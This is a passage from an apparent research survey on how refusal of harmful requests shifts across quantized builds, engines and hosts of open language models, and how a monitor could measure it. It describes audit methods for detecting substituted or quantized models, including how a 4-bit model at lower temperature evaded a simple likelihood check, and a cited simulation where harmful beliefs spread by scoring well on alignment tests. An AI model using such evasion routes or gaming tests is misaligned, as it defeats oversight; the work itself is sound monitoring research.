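If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is 0.5. Licenses changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and tasks changed at a rate of 23%.

Most mutations went in one direction, with licenses becoming more permissive and language lists shrinking toward English. Laufer and colleagues call this tendency *drift*. In population genetics, *drift* means random change in how common each variant is, which happens because each generation is a finite sample of the previous one. Trait drift is different from both and can have any cause.

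One-way mutation can move an average without any selection. Seth and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data usually lowers refusal. If that holds for most public fine-tunes, refusal will fall from parent to child even if users copy every model equally often. Laufer and colleagues showed that models have family trees, but they didn't track refusal or any other measured behavior, so their study doesn't show that refusal is inherited.

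Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that the things that evolve are whole trained models and their lineages. Training within a single run counts as development, like an animal growing up. The models form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold:

- Descendants inherit much of their structure from their parents.
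- Lineages differ because of changes that they pass on.
- People copy, keep or build on a lineage more often if it does better in deployment.
- Success in deployment depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

Predicting where such a population is heading takes further assumptions, for example that a model's success doesn't depend on which rivals are popular. Dalla Riva thinks these assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than the commercial market.

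*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues the opposite, that modern AI systems naturally lack heritable variation because many are single, monolithic models. That fairly describes one model, but a public repository contains many fine-tuned variants of the same model, and people build on those variants.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, borrows the mathematics of population genetics. In this framework, training a model on a finite sample of its parent's output corresponds to genetic drift, merging models corresponds to sexual reproduction, and adding real data corresponds to immigration. With drift alone, diversity shrinks by a fixed fraction in each generation:

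expected diversity after t generations = starting diversity × (1 − 1/n)^t

Diversity is the chance that two randomly drawn pieces of knowledge differ, and n is the number of samples each child learns from. When n is 200, about 61% of the diversity remains after 100 generations.

Gilestro also ran three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for six generations. Each lineage learned a new skill every generation and passed its trained weights on. Lineages that never merged reached an accuracy of 0.80, while those that had to merge with another lineage every time fell to 0.27. No lineage left more descendants than another, so the main experiment had inheritance and variation but no selection. In a follow-up, Gilestro replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. The lineages that never merged improved sooner, but their final accuracy hardly changed (0.804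 compared with 0.796).

These results support inheritance more strongly than selection. The fitness function is the rule that determines which models leave descendants, and Gilestro regards it as the open problem because whoever runs the population writes it. In a public repository, many users decide separately which files to copy, and their reasons may be unrelated to refusal.

### Which settings survive copying

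A temperature set for one request lasts only for that request, while a build stays the same each time someone downloads it. The rest of a configuration falls between these extremes.

| Part of the configuration | What happens when someone copies the model |
|---|---|
| Temperature set for one request | It disappears |
| Batch size | It depends on the new server's load |
| Attention-cache format | The new host chooses it |
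| Default setting of an engine | It stays only if the new user runs the same engine |
| Chat template stored with the weights | It travels with the file |
| Rounding of the weights | It travels with the file |

Animal breeders have an equation for the difference between a trait that parents have and a trait that they pass on. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it as:

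response = selection differential × heritability

The selection differential is the difference between the average trait value of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on to their offspring.

Suppose half the copies of a model use greedy decoding and comply with 20% of harmful requests, while the other half sample at temperature 1 and comply with 24%. Developers happen to base three times as many new models on the second half as on the first. The average over the chosen parents is 23%, one point above the population's 22%. But the new models' users choose their own temperatures, in the same proportions as before, so the next average is 22% again. Heritability is zero, so selection doesn't change the average. A popular engine's default, such as the repetition penalty that Pape and colleagues found in Ollama,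 can last longer, but it spreads with the engine rather than with a model.

Plain copies of a build inherit its refusal shifts almost perfectly, since everyone who downloads the file gets the same rounding errors. Someone can also deliberately make a build misbehave, and plain copies would inherit that too. Few builds have modified descendants, however. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but none of the quantized models did. Laufer and colleagues left quantized models out of their similarity analysis because these models so rarely have descendants.

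A modified descendant of a quantized build may not keep the build's refusal shift. A developer can train a small add-on using a 4-bit build and then attach the add-on to the 16-bit original, which doesn't have the build's rounding error. Kaya's results suggest that this would also remove much of the refusal shift, at least for the two models in that experiment.

### The Price equation with two builds

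The Price equation splits a change in a population's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to everything else. Frank writes it in a form equivalent to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

- **z** is a member's trait, here the percentage of harmful requests it fulfils.
- **z̄** is the population's average of z, and **Δz̄** is the change in that average.
- **w** is a member's fitness, the number of copies it has at the end for each copy at the start, and **w̄** is the average fitness.
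- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with a higher z leave more copies.
- **Δz**, without the bar, is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its descendants.
- **E** means the average over the starting population.

Take one unchanged model with two builds, and suppose the total number of copies stays the same, so w̄ is 1.

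| | 16-bit build | 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (z) | 20% | 30% |
| Share at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Share at the end | 40% | 60% |
| Fitness (w) | 0.5 | 3 |

Average compliance rises from 22% to 26%. To get the covariance, multiply each build's starting share by its distance from average fitness and its distance from average compliance, then add the results:

Cov(w, z) = 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) × (20 − 22) + 0.2 × (3 − 1) × (30 − 22) = 0.8 + 3.2 = 4 points

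Neither build changed, so Δz is zero for both and the second term is zero. If builds are the members of the population, all 4 points come from the covariance between copying and compliance.

If we count lineages as the members, none of the rise is selection between lineages. One lineage makes up the whole population at both times, so its copying can't covary with anything. Its average compliance rose from 22% to 26%, and all 4 points fall in the second term. A real change from fine-tuning would also appear there, so a monitor that counts lineages can't treat the second term as evidence that anyone retrained a model.

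The two counts are compatible. Frank shows that the equation can be applied again inside each group, which separates selection between lineages from selection between builds of one lineage. Suppose the model above grows from 50% to 60% of a larger population, while a second lineage shrinks from 50% to 40%. The second lineage has a single build, which complies 10% of the time. Average compliance rises from 16% to 19.6%. Of that 3.6-point rise, 1.2 points come from the first lineage's growth and 2.4 from the spread of its 4-bit build.

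Critics call the equation a tautology because it is true of any two populations whose members a researcher can link as ancestors and descendants. Frank, who used the word first, agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity but argues that the split it makes is useful. The criticism still matters for forecasting, because the covariance describes a change that has already happened and won't stay the same even if users' habits do. If the 4-bit build in the two-build example again spreads six times as fast as the 16-bit one, its share will reach 90% and average compliance 29%, a rise of 3 points compared with 4 the first time. The average can never pass 30%, because neither build complies more often than that.

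Fine-tuning has no such ceiling, since each new model can comply more than its parent. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behavior is fixed and only each type's share of the population changes, from Lamarckian evolution, in which members also pass on what they have learned. The two builds fit the Darwinian case, and a chain of fine-tuned models is closer to the Lamarckian one. Selection among existing builds therefore cannot explain a steady rise in compliance that passes the rate of every one of them.

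The basic equation also assumes that every current member has an ancestor. A model trained from scratch has none, so a monitor needs an extended version that Frank describes, which has a separate term for newcomers.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A covariance between copying and compliance doesn't mean users want compliance, because some third factor could raise both, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out.

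The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection of" and "selection for" to describe this in 1984, and restates them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with the trait have higher average fitness, but selection *for* it only if having the trait causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles. In the 2008 version, the toy has round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles fall through, but they do so because they are round, so there is selection of redness but selection for roundness.

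In the example above, users may have chosen the 4-bit build because it fits in their computer's memory. Kurt's 4-bit Llama file, for example, was less than a third of the original's size. If size is the reason, there was selection for small files and selection of higher compliance. The population's average compliance rises by the same 4 points whether users chose the build for its size or its compliance, but their reason affects which builds they choose later. If a toolmaker releases an equally small build that complies with only 20% of requests, only users who want compliance have a reason to avoid it.

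With only two builds, a monitor can't separate these explanations, because the smaller build is also the more compliant one. Four builds are enough in principle:

| Build | Share at the start | Fitness | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 20% compliance | 40% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Large, 30% compliance | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Small, 20% compliance | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Small, 30% compliance | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

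Average compliance rises from 25% to 26.5%, although builds of the same size spread equally fast whatever their compliance. *Contextual analysis*, which Frank describes as an extension of the Price equation, uses a regression to divide a rise like this between the two traits. With average fitness at 1, it gives:

change due to selection = (effect of compliance on fitness × variance of compliance) + (effect of size on fitness × covariance of size and compliance)

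If we score large builds as 0 and small ones as 1, the effect of compliance is 0, the effect of size is 1 and the covariance is 1.5 points, so the whole rise comes from size.

Real builds could support a comparison like this. Kaya's default and AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B use the same number of bits per weight, but their shifts in jailbreak compliance differ by 11 points. If the more compliant of two such builds kept gaining users, that would be some evidence of selection for compliance. It wouldn't be proof, because a regression adjusts only for measured traits, and a build might gain users for an unmeasured reason, such as being the file that a popular program downloads by default.

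Defaults also make it harder to rule out luck. If 1,000 users each picked a build at random, a 20% share would typically move by only about 1 point, so a jump to 60% could hardly be chance. But if a program changes its default file, one person's decision can move thousands of copies at once, and the monitor would have only one independent choice to learn from, however many copies it counted.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows how a harmful trait can spread this way. Each simulated model had a set of beliefs, and each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world. Models with higher test scores left more descendants, while true value had no direct effect on copying. When score and value were unrelated, beliefs that were harmful but scored well made up 25% of beliefs at the start, according to Eicher's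 formula, and about 35% on average after selection. When score and value matched perfectly, their share was zero. Selection favored high test scores, and some harmful beliefs spread because they scored well. Real models don't hold beliefs as separate numbers, so the result supports the mechanism without showing how strong it is in practice.

### The case for counting builds

Dalla Riva treats trained models and their lineages as the members of the population. The table of correspondences lists fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as the ways they reproduce, but not quantization. A monitor that followed this account could treat builds as different ways of running one member and adjust its average for the mix of builds.

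The opposing view is that builds should count because users encounter their behavior. In the two-build example, someone who sends 100 harmful requests to randomly chosen copies gets 26 of them fulfilled at the end instead of 22, whether or not the lineage changed.

A distinction from the philosophy of biology supports this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates *replicators*, which pass on copies of themselves, from *interactors*, which deal directly with the environment. A deer is an interactor, and its genes are replicators. A build is both, because people copy the file and the running file answers their requests. A temperature setting affects the answers, but nobody copies it along with the model.

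Counting builds raises two objections. The first is that uploaders could change the population by making more files. A monitor that gave every file equal weight would count Kurt's Llama model thirteen times, once for each build. Weighting each build by how much it is used avoids this problem. The second is that builds rarely have modified descendants, so changes don't accumulate as they can through repeated fine-tuning. That limits how far selection among builds can go, but a single round of selection can still move the average by several points.

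The stronger case is for counting builds by use and grouping them by lineage. The monitor would then report a 4-point rise from selection among one model's builds and none from selection between lineages. If it reported only "4 points of selection", a developer might retrain an unchanged model when replacing one popular file would have been enough.

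## Should a monitor measure a reference copy or the copies in use?

A monitor has to decide which copies of a model to test. *Reference testing* runs every model in one fixed configuration. *As-served testing* runs each copy the way its host or user does. *Paired testing* compares each build with its original on the same prompts, alongside a null comparison.

The two-build example from the previous section shows how results from a reference copy differ from results from the copies in use. The 16-bit build complied with 20% of harmful requests and the 4-bit build with 30%. The 4-bit build's share of copies grew from 20% to 60%.

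| Policy | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference testing | Has the lineage changed? | 20% at both dates |
| As-served testing | What do users encounter? | A rise from 22% to 26% |
| Paired testing | What does this build do to refusal? | +10 points at both dates |

All three results are correct, but a monitor that published only the reference result would miss the rise in users' exposure. With only the as-served result, it couldn't tell whether anyone had retrained the model.

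### One configuration for every model

To test reference copies, a monitor might run each model's original weights in the same version of the same inference engine, with greedy decoding, a fixed limit on reply length and the developer's chat template. If a new release refuses less than the previous one, a configuration change can't be the reason.

Masoudian and colleagues make a good case for matched settings, although they write about benchmarks in general. They recommend that researchers report the program, its exact version and every generation setting, and use greedy decoding to compare programs. Their data also show how much matching the settings helps. They counted the statistically significant differences between each of four programs and a direct call to Transformers on 33 combinations of model and measure.

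| Program | Differences with default settings | Differences with greedy decoding and matched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers pipeline | 19 | 0 |
| LangChain | 18 | 16 |
| vLLM | 22 | 10 |
| Ollama | 27 | 20 |

Matching the settings removed every difference between the pipeline and the direct call, which run the same model code, but left most of the differences between Ollama and the direct call. A reference configuration therefore has to specify the program as well as the settings. However, the tests covered only 16-bit models and didn't measure refusal.

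Reference testing leaves the builds people use untested. If users had moved from the original Llama-3.2-1B to the AWQ and GPTQ builds that refused far less often in Kadadekar's tests, a monitor that tested only the original would have recorded no change. The reference also can't stay fixed forever, because an old engine may not load a new model.

### Copies as people run them

In the batching study, Kadadekar recommends *exact-stack* testing, or testing refusal at the host's batch setting. The tester also runs ordinary ability questions through the same setup to see whether a change affects refusal in particular or every kind of answer. Kadadekar also advises correcting the scorer's errors and reporting rare flips in one direction separately from the average.

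Batching changed so few labels in that study that it is a weak reason for the policy. Settings with larger effects, such as a low-bit attention cache, are a stronger reason, because a test of the weight file alone would miss those effects.

Ferrara argued in August 2026 that an evaluation is valid only for the copy that the evaluator tested. Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration of that copy, and calls this "a small, cheap, and specific ask". Ferrara also proposes re-evaluating compressed builds with open-ended questions in more than one language, which costs more.

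Ferrara's evidence at the time concerned stereotypes, and the revised study weakened it. Naming the configuration is still useful, because readers of a safety report need to know which copy it describes even if most copies behave alike. A bit-width label isn't enough to identify the copy. Ferrara warned in August that labels understate how heavily a build has been compressed, but the labels on the two "3-bit" builds in the revised study overstated it, since both builds stored more bits than labeled.

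As-served results measure users' average exposure only if the monitor weights them by use:

average exposure = sum over all copies of (share of requests × harmful-compliance rate)

Usage data are scarce. Patodiya cites an internet scan that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted services, including 155,423 running Ollama. The scan doesn't show how many requests each server answers, and it leaves out computers that aren't reachable from the internet.

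The bigger problem is that as-served testing doesn't separate the possible causes of a change. If compliance on a hosted model rises by 4 points, the host may have changed the build, the cache format or the chat template, or the developer may have released new weights. And if new weights lower compliance by 4 points while a new build raises it by 4, measured compliance stays the same, although both changes matter to someone choosing what to run next.

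### Each build against its original

Paired testing separates these causes by changing one thing at a time. To test the llama.cpp builds this way, Kaya made a new 16-bit baseline in llama.cpp. It differed from the MLX baseline by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for the other. Neither gap was significant, but comparing the llama.cpp builds with the MLX baseline would have included these gaps in the measured effect of rounding.

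A small test can miss a real change, so finding "no significant shift" doesn't show that a build matches its original. Kaya therefore called two copies equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay entirely within 5 points of zero. With a forced start, the 4-bit Llama met this standard by the judge's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. By the human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to show equivalence.

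A 5-point margin is also wide for a monitor meant to detect a 3-point drift. With the 18% churn that Kaya found at 4 bits, the earlier standard-error formula implies that a 2-point margin requires at least 1,200 prompts, even if the measured shift is zero.

A single null comparison can also be misleading. The 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than the original, a difference that was significant on its own but not after correction for multiple tests. A monitor that had run only this comparison might have set its noise level too high.

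Paired testing takes more runs than reference testing because a model can have many quantized builds. Patodiya's 305 Ollama files covered 35 model variants, and 291 of the files were quantized. Reference testing would take 35 runs, while paired testing would take 326, one for each original and each quantized build. With Kaya's 562 prompts, reference testing would produce about 20,000 replies and paired testing about 183,000. Automatic judging is feasible at that scale, since Prasad and Pal judged 322,000 replies. Human labeling is harder to scale, as Kaya had to read 800 replies to check three builds.

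Kaya suggests using 8-bit builds where memory allows and testing every 4-bit build against its original, because nothing in the study predicted which builds would shift. This comparison measures a build's effect on one set of prompts, but it doesn't show how many people use the build. It also requires access to both copies, which hosted services rarely give.

### Checking what a host runs

A monitor can verify a downloaded file exactly by rebuilding it from the original weights, as Patodiya did. But it receives only text from a hosted model, so it has to trust the host's description or infer the configuration from the replies.

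According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest hosts choose their own temperature, token cut-offs, repetition penalties, system prompts and engines, usually without documenting them. A dishonest host may answer some requests with a cheaper model. A host can also misdescribe its service without knowing it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

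One way to check a host is to send the same prompts to it and to a trusted copy, many times each, and compare the two sets of replies. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Gao and others, which measures the similarity of two replies by how many positions hold the same character or token. The basic calculation is:

distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the host's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

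If two replies from the same source match at 60% of positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 55%, the distance is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this distance, a tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the result is at least as large.

Shorter replies make such tests cheaper. When asked for a random number, models return some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that repeats several such questions, compares the spread of answers to each, and combines the results into one verdict. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only one token per answer.

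*One Token Is Enough* reports that Gao and others found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the Llama services they audited. But a deviation alone doesn't show its cause, and quantized copies are hard to identify from their replies. Karvonen and colleagues report that a test by Zhu and others could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from their originals. Patodiya cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a host substitutes a quantized copy or switches models for only some requests.

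If a monitor misses an 8-bit copy, its refusal measurements usually change little, since most 8-bit copies tested so far behaved like their originals. Average behavior also changes little when a host only occasionally substitutes a different copy. If the host sends 10% of requests to a copy that complies 10 percentage points more often, overall compliance rises by 1 percentage point.

Many of these tests are designed to detect cheating rather than track refusal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes in temperature and decoding because they earn a host no extra profit when it bills by the token. *API-TAIL* treats such changes as legitimate and warns that comparison with a single reference setup would confuse them with substitution. But anyone monitoring refusal needs to know about these changes even if the host is honest, and passing a substitution test doesn't show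 that the configuration stayed the same.

### Replaying the host's replies

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", needs less data because it checks each token instead of comparing whole replies. The tester asks the host for greedy replies, then feeds each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. At every position, the trusted copy gives each possible token a score. The tester calculates:

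margin = score of the trusted copy's top token − score of the host's token

The margin is zero if the two tokens are the same. If the trusted copy scores "know" at 12.1 and "have" at 12.0 (invented figures), a host that wrote "have" gets a margin of 0.1. An honest host differs from the trusted copy mostly at near-ties like this, while quantization produces larger margins more often. The tester averages the margins over many tokens and compares that average with those of known configurations.

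The method also works at higher temperatures if the host shares its random seed. Many engines sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total. A tester with the same seed can add the same numbers. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest setups.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the average margin separates altered configurations from honest ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered configuration scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

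| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 attention cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A few hundred tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights, so regular checks require little compute. The shared seed also makes the test harder to evade. A simpler check measures how likely the host's tokens are on average under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues evaded that check by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, but DiFR still detected the model.

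These detection rates depend on which setups count as honest. When the team ran the original Qwen3-30B-A3B in Transformers instead of vLLM, the average margin was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy in vLLM. They left the Transformers runs out of their main analysis of this model. A monitor that calibrated the test only on vLLM could therefore mistake an honest host that uses another engine for one that serves a 4-bit copy. The two smaller models showed no such gap.

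In November 2025, the team tested five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B, using greedy decoding and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit original. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an FP8 copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

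The margin doesn't show whether refusal has changed. In Kaya's experiment, errors of the same size changed refusal by different amounts and in different directions, so a large margin is a reason to repeat the refusal test but can't replace it. The audit prompts were also ordinary chat requests, which would not reveal a filter that acts only on harmful ones. A dishonest host that doesn't share its sampling seeds could run the original model for greedy requests and a cheaper copy for the rest.

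Cooperating hosts can make checking much faster by sending a compressed record of the model's activations with each reply. This method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. Both methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

Official guidance now covers most of the settings discussed here. The most detailed advice is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It advises evaluators to:

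- document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens);
- record the model version, the host and any known serving details, because hosts can differ in quantization and context length;
- keep full logs with the prompt templates and scoring settings;
- state whether safeguards were on or off.

The network also warns that quantization, engine bugs and faulty chat templates can degrade a model without obviously affecting average scores. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. If those scores measure only ability, this check would miss the builds that kept their quality but refused less often. The document mainly covers tests of ability and explicitly excludes refusal testing and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

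The network gives evaluators two principles that can conflict when they choose between a reference copy and the copies in use. Comparability favors fixed settings, while external validity favors the conditions of real use. The network says scoring should always be the same across models, but the settings for generating replies can depend on the purpose of the test.

Other bodies give similar advice in less detail. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators at least describe the tested model or system and its settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which was open for comment until the end of March.

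It is unclear whether any binding rule requires developers to retest compressed builds. Ferrara names the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that increasingly rely on evaluations, but doesn't identify a duty to retest in either. According to the network, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to show external validity and reproducibility. A developer who tested a model at 16 bits and released it at 4 bits might therefore have to explain why the results still apply, but this is an inference from a general requirement.

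A duty on developers might also miss many of the copies in use, because registry operators and volunteers often make the builds. Patodiya found that none of the registries in the study documented even a basic test of whether their files worked.

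## Separating configuration from change in the models: a procedure with numbers

Reference, as-served and paired testing answer different questions. A monitor that combines them can estimate how much of a change in average refusal comes from the models and how much from the way people run them. No study has tested a complete procedure for doing so. The one below is a synthesis of steps that researchers recommend separately:

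1. Record the full configuration of every copy in the test, and of the judge.
2. Run null comparisons on the same prompts.
3. Test a panel of several lineages, each in the same few common builds.
4. Keep some of these copies unchanged from one round of testing to the next.
5. Repeat samples wherever decoding is random.

### Records and null comparisons

Larsen's configuration record is a useful template. It lists the engine and its version, the supporting software, the GPU, the batch size, the temperatures and random seeds, the reply length limit, the chat template and the lack of a system prompt. Kaya adds a hash of each original model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. A monitor should also save the cache format and, where the software reports it, the kernel.

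The judge's settings matter too. Larsen did not set a temperature for one of the judges, so it ran at its provider's default of 1.0. That is a likely reason it sometimes gave identical replies different labels.

The choice of engine still matters when testing at a realistic temperature. Pape and colleagues found that gaps in math scores between engines were nearly the same at temperature 0.7 as with greedy decoding. The gaps also persisted on a different type of GPU, where Llama-3.1-8B's scores varied by 11 points between engines. Averaging many samples reduces sampling noise but does not remove any engine effect.

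For the null comparison, a monitor can use an 8-bit build, as Kaya did, and restarts of the same server. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend restarting the quantized build more than once and taking the largest difference between any two runs as the noise level. They report each quantization effect as a multiple of that noise. On their 2,400 questions, 4-bit builds changed 3.8 to 7 times as many choices as the largest change that didn't involve quantization. For the 8-bit Q8_0 builds, the ratios were only 1.05 and 1.14, but that noise was measured by restarting a different build, NVFP4, in vLLM. Restarting the 16-bit originals in llama.cpp, the engine that ran the Q8_0 builds, changed no choices, so the effect of Q8_0 was clearly above the noise in its own engine. The repeats require a few thousand extra model calls per configuration.

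### A crossed panel

In a crossed panel, every lineage appears in every configuration. Otherwise, a monitor that tested Llama mostly at 4 bits and Qwen mostly at 16 could not separate the effect of the lineage from that of the build. Each build also needs a 16-bit baseline in its own engine. A small panel might use these five configurations:

| Configuration | Engine | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | vLLM | Baseline for the AWQ build |
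| 4-bit AWQ | vLLM | A common build on servers |
| 16-bit original | llama.cpp | Baseline for the two GGUF builds |
| Q8_0 | llama.cpp | Null comparison |
| Q4_K_M | llama.cpp | A common build on personal computers |

Comparing the two 16-bit copies also shows the effect of the engine. Eight lineages give 40 combinations, so 560 harmful prompts would produce 22,400 greedy replies per round, plus the replies to harmless prompts and ability questions. The panel holds batch size constant because it has little effect on refusal. Kadadekar likewise advises testing quantization first, then batching, then the mix of requests in a batch.

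Three or four lineages are too few to represent a population. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, the estimated variance between three rating models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Even with eight lineages, and assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance runs from about 0.4 to 4 times the estimate. Results from a panel of eight can describe those eight lineages well, but they give only a rough idea of how much other lineages differ.

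Some combinations will be missing because a build fails, as Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B did. In the tutorial, deleting 3% of the ratings at random hardly changed the results. But builds don't fail at random, so a monitor should report failures separately instead of treating them as ordinary missing data.

Some copies should keep the same file, engine version, settings and prompts between rounds. Their behavior can't really have changed, so if their measured rate moves by more than the difference in the null comparison, something in the test has changed. If the current judge labels last year's saved replies differently than last year's judge did, the judge is at least part of the cause.

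### Why the model needs an interaction

A statistical model can then combine the results. It usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate (here, everything that isn't compliance). A compliance rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 20% has ln(20 ÷ 80), or −1.39. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so the model can't predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. The basic equation is:

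log-odds of compliance = lineage + configuration + (lineage × configuration) + time

- The **lineage** term is the lineage's compliance in the baseline configuration.
- The **configuration** term is the average effect of a build or engine across lineages.
- The **interaction**, lineage × configuration, is the amount by which that effect differs in a particular lineage.
- The **time** term is a change between rounds that all copies share.

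The unchanged copies show how much of the time term comes from the test itself. If a developer updates only one lineage, the monitor also needs a separate time term for that lineage.

It should also include a term for each prompt, because some requests are easier to refuse than others. Models with such terms are called generalized linear mixed models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit models of this kind for AI benchmarks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits one with a term for each prompt and an interaction between two test conditions, using results that include a safety benchmark.

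Dropping the interaction leaves a single estimate for the effect of 4-bit rounding, which can hide opposite effects in different models. In Kaya's results on SORRY-Bench, the same 4-bit format raised compliance by 3.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 3.8 in Qwen3-4B, and lowered it by 5.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. All three intervals exclude zero, but the average is only +0.7 points. Without the interaction, a monitor would wrongly conclude that the format hardly affects any of the three models.

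Pooling results across models can also hide a shift in one of them. In Kaya's forced-start test, only Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly. With the three models combined, 138 labels changed toward harm and 112 away from it, which is not a significant difference.

However, an interaction can appear just because effects are measured in log-odds. A rise of six percentage points adds 0.54 to the log-odds when it starts from 10%, but only 0.34 when it starts from 20%. A monitor should therefore convert its estimates back to percentages before deciding that two lineages respond differently.

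Estimating a separate effect for every combination makes each estimate noisier. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), addresses this with *partial pooling*, which pulls each estimate toward the average of similar ones, most strongly where data are scarce. Kaya's exploratory results suggest why this would help, since estimates that stand out in a small sample are often partly luck. Llama's shift with jailbreaks shrank from −14.5 points on the first 200 prompts to −10.3 on the 400 reserved ones, and Qwen3's shrank by more than half.

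### How many prompts a comparison takes

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift that the monitor wants to detect and on the churn. For a paired comparison:

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, ψ is the churn and δ is the shift, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of size δ. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The table applies the formula to the lowest and roughly the highest churn among Kaya's 4-bit builds with a forced start.

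| Churn | 5-point shift | 3-point shift | 2-point shift | 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 250 prompts | 700 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 18% | 560 prompts | 1,600 | 3,500 | 14,100 |

Kaya's 562 forced-start prompts were therefore about enough to detect a 5-point shift at 18% churn. They would have detected a 3-point shift only about 39% of the time.

Detecting a 2-point difference may take more prompts than the usual tests contain. Adding all of SORRY-Bench to Larsen's prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench would give only about 1,300 prompts. Rewording existing requests adds less information than writing new ones, because a model tends to treat versions of the same request alike. Kaya therefore grouped the reworded SORRY-Bench prompts by their 120 underlying questions when calculating intervals.

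Using the same prompts for both copies reduces the number of prompts needed. If one copy complies with 20% of requests and the other with 25%, detecting the difference takes about 560 prompts per copy when they share prompts and about 1,090 when they don't. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons, with an interval for the difference, because noise that affects both copies cancels.

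The formula assumes the standard version of McNemar's test, which checks whether significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other. Kaya used the exact version. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version misses more real differences in small samples, while the "mid-p" version performs almost as well as the standard one. With hundreds of changed labels, the choice of version should matter little.

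Testing more builds increases the number of prompts needed. Two 4-bit builds of each of eight lineages make 16 comparisons. If no build had shifted and the tests were independent, a 5% threshold would give a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 16 reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 5-point shift from 560 to about 1,030.

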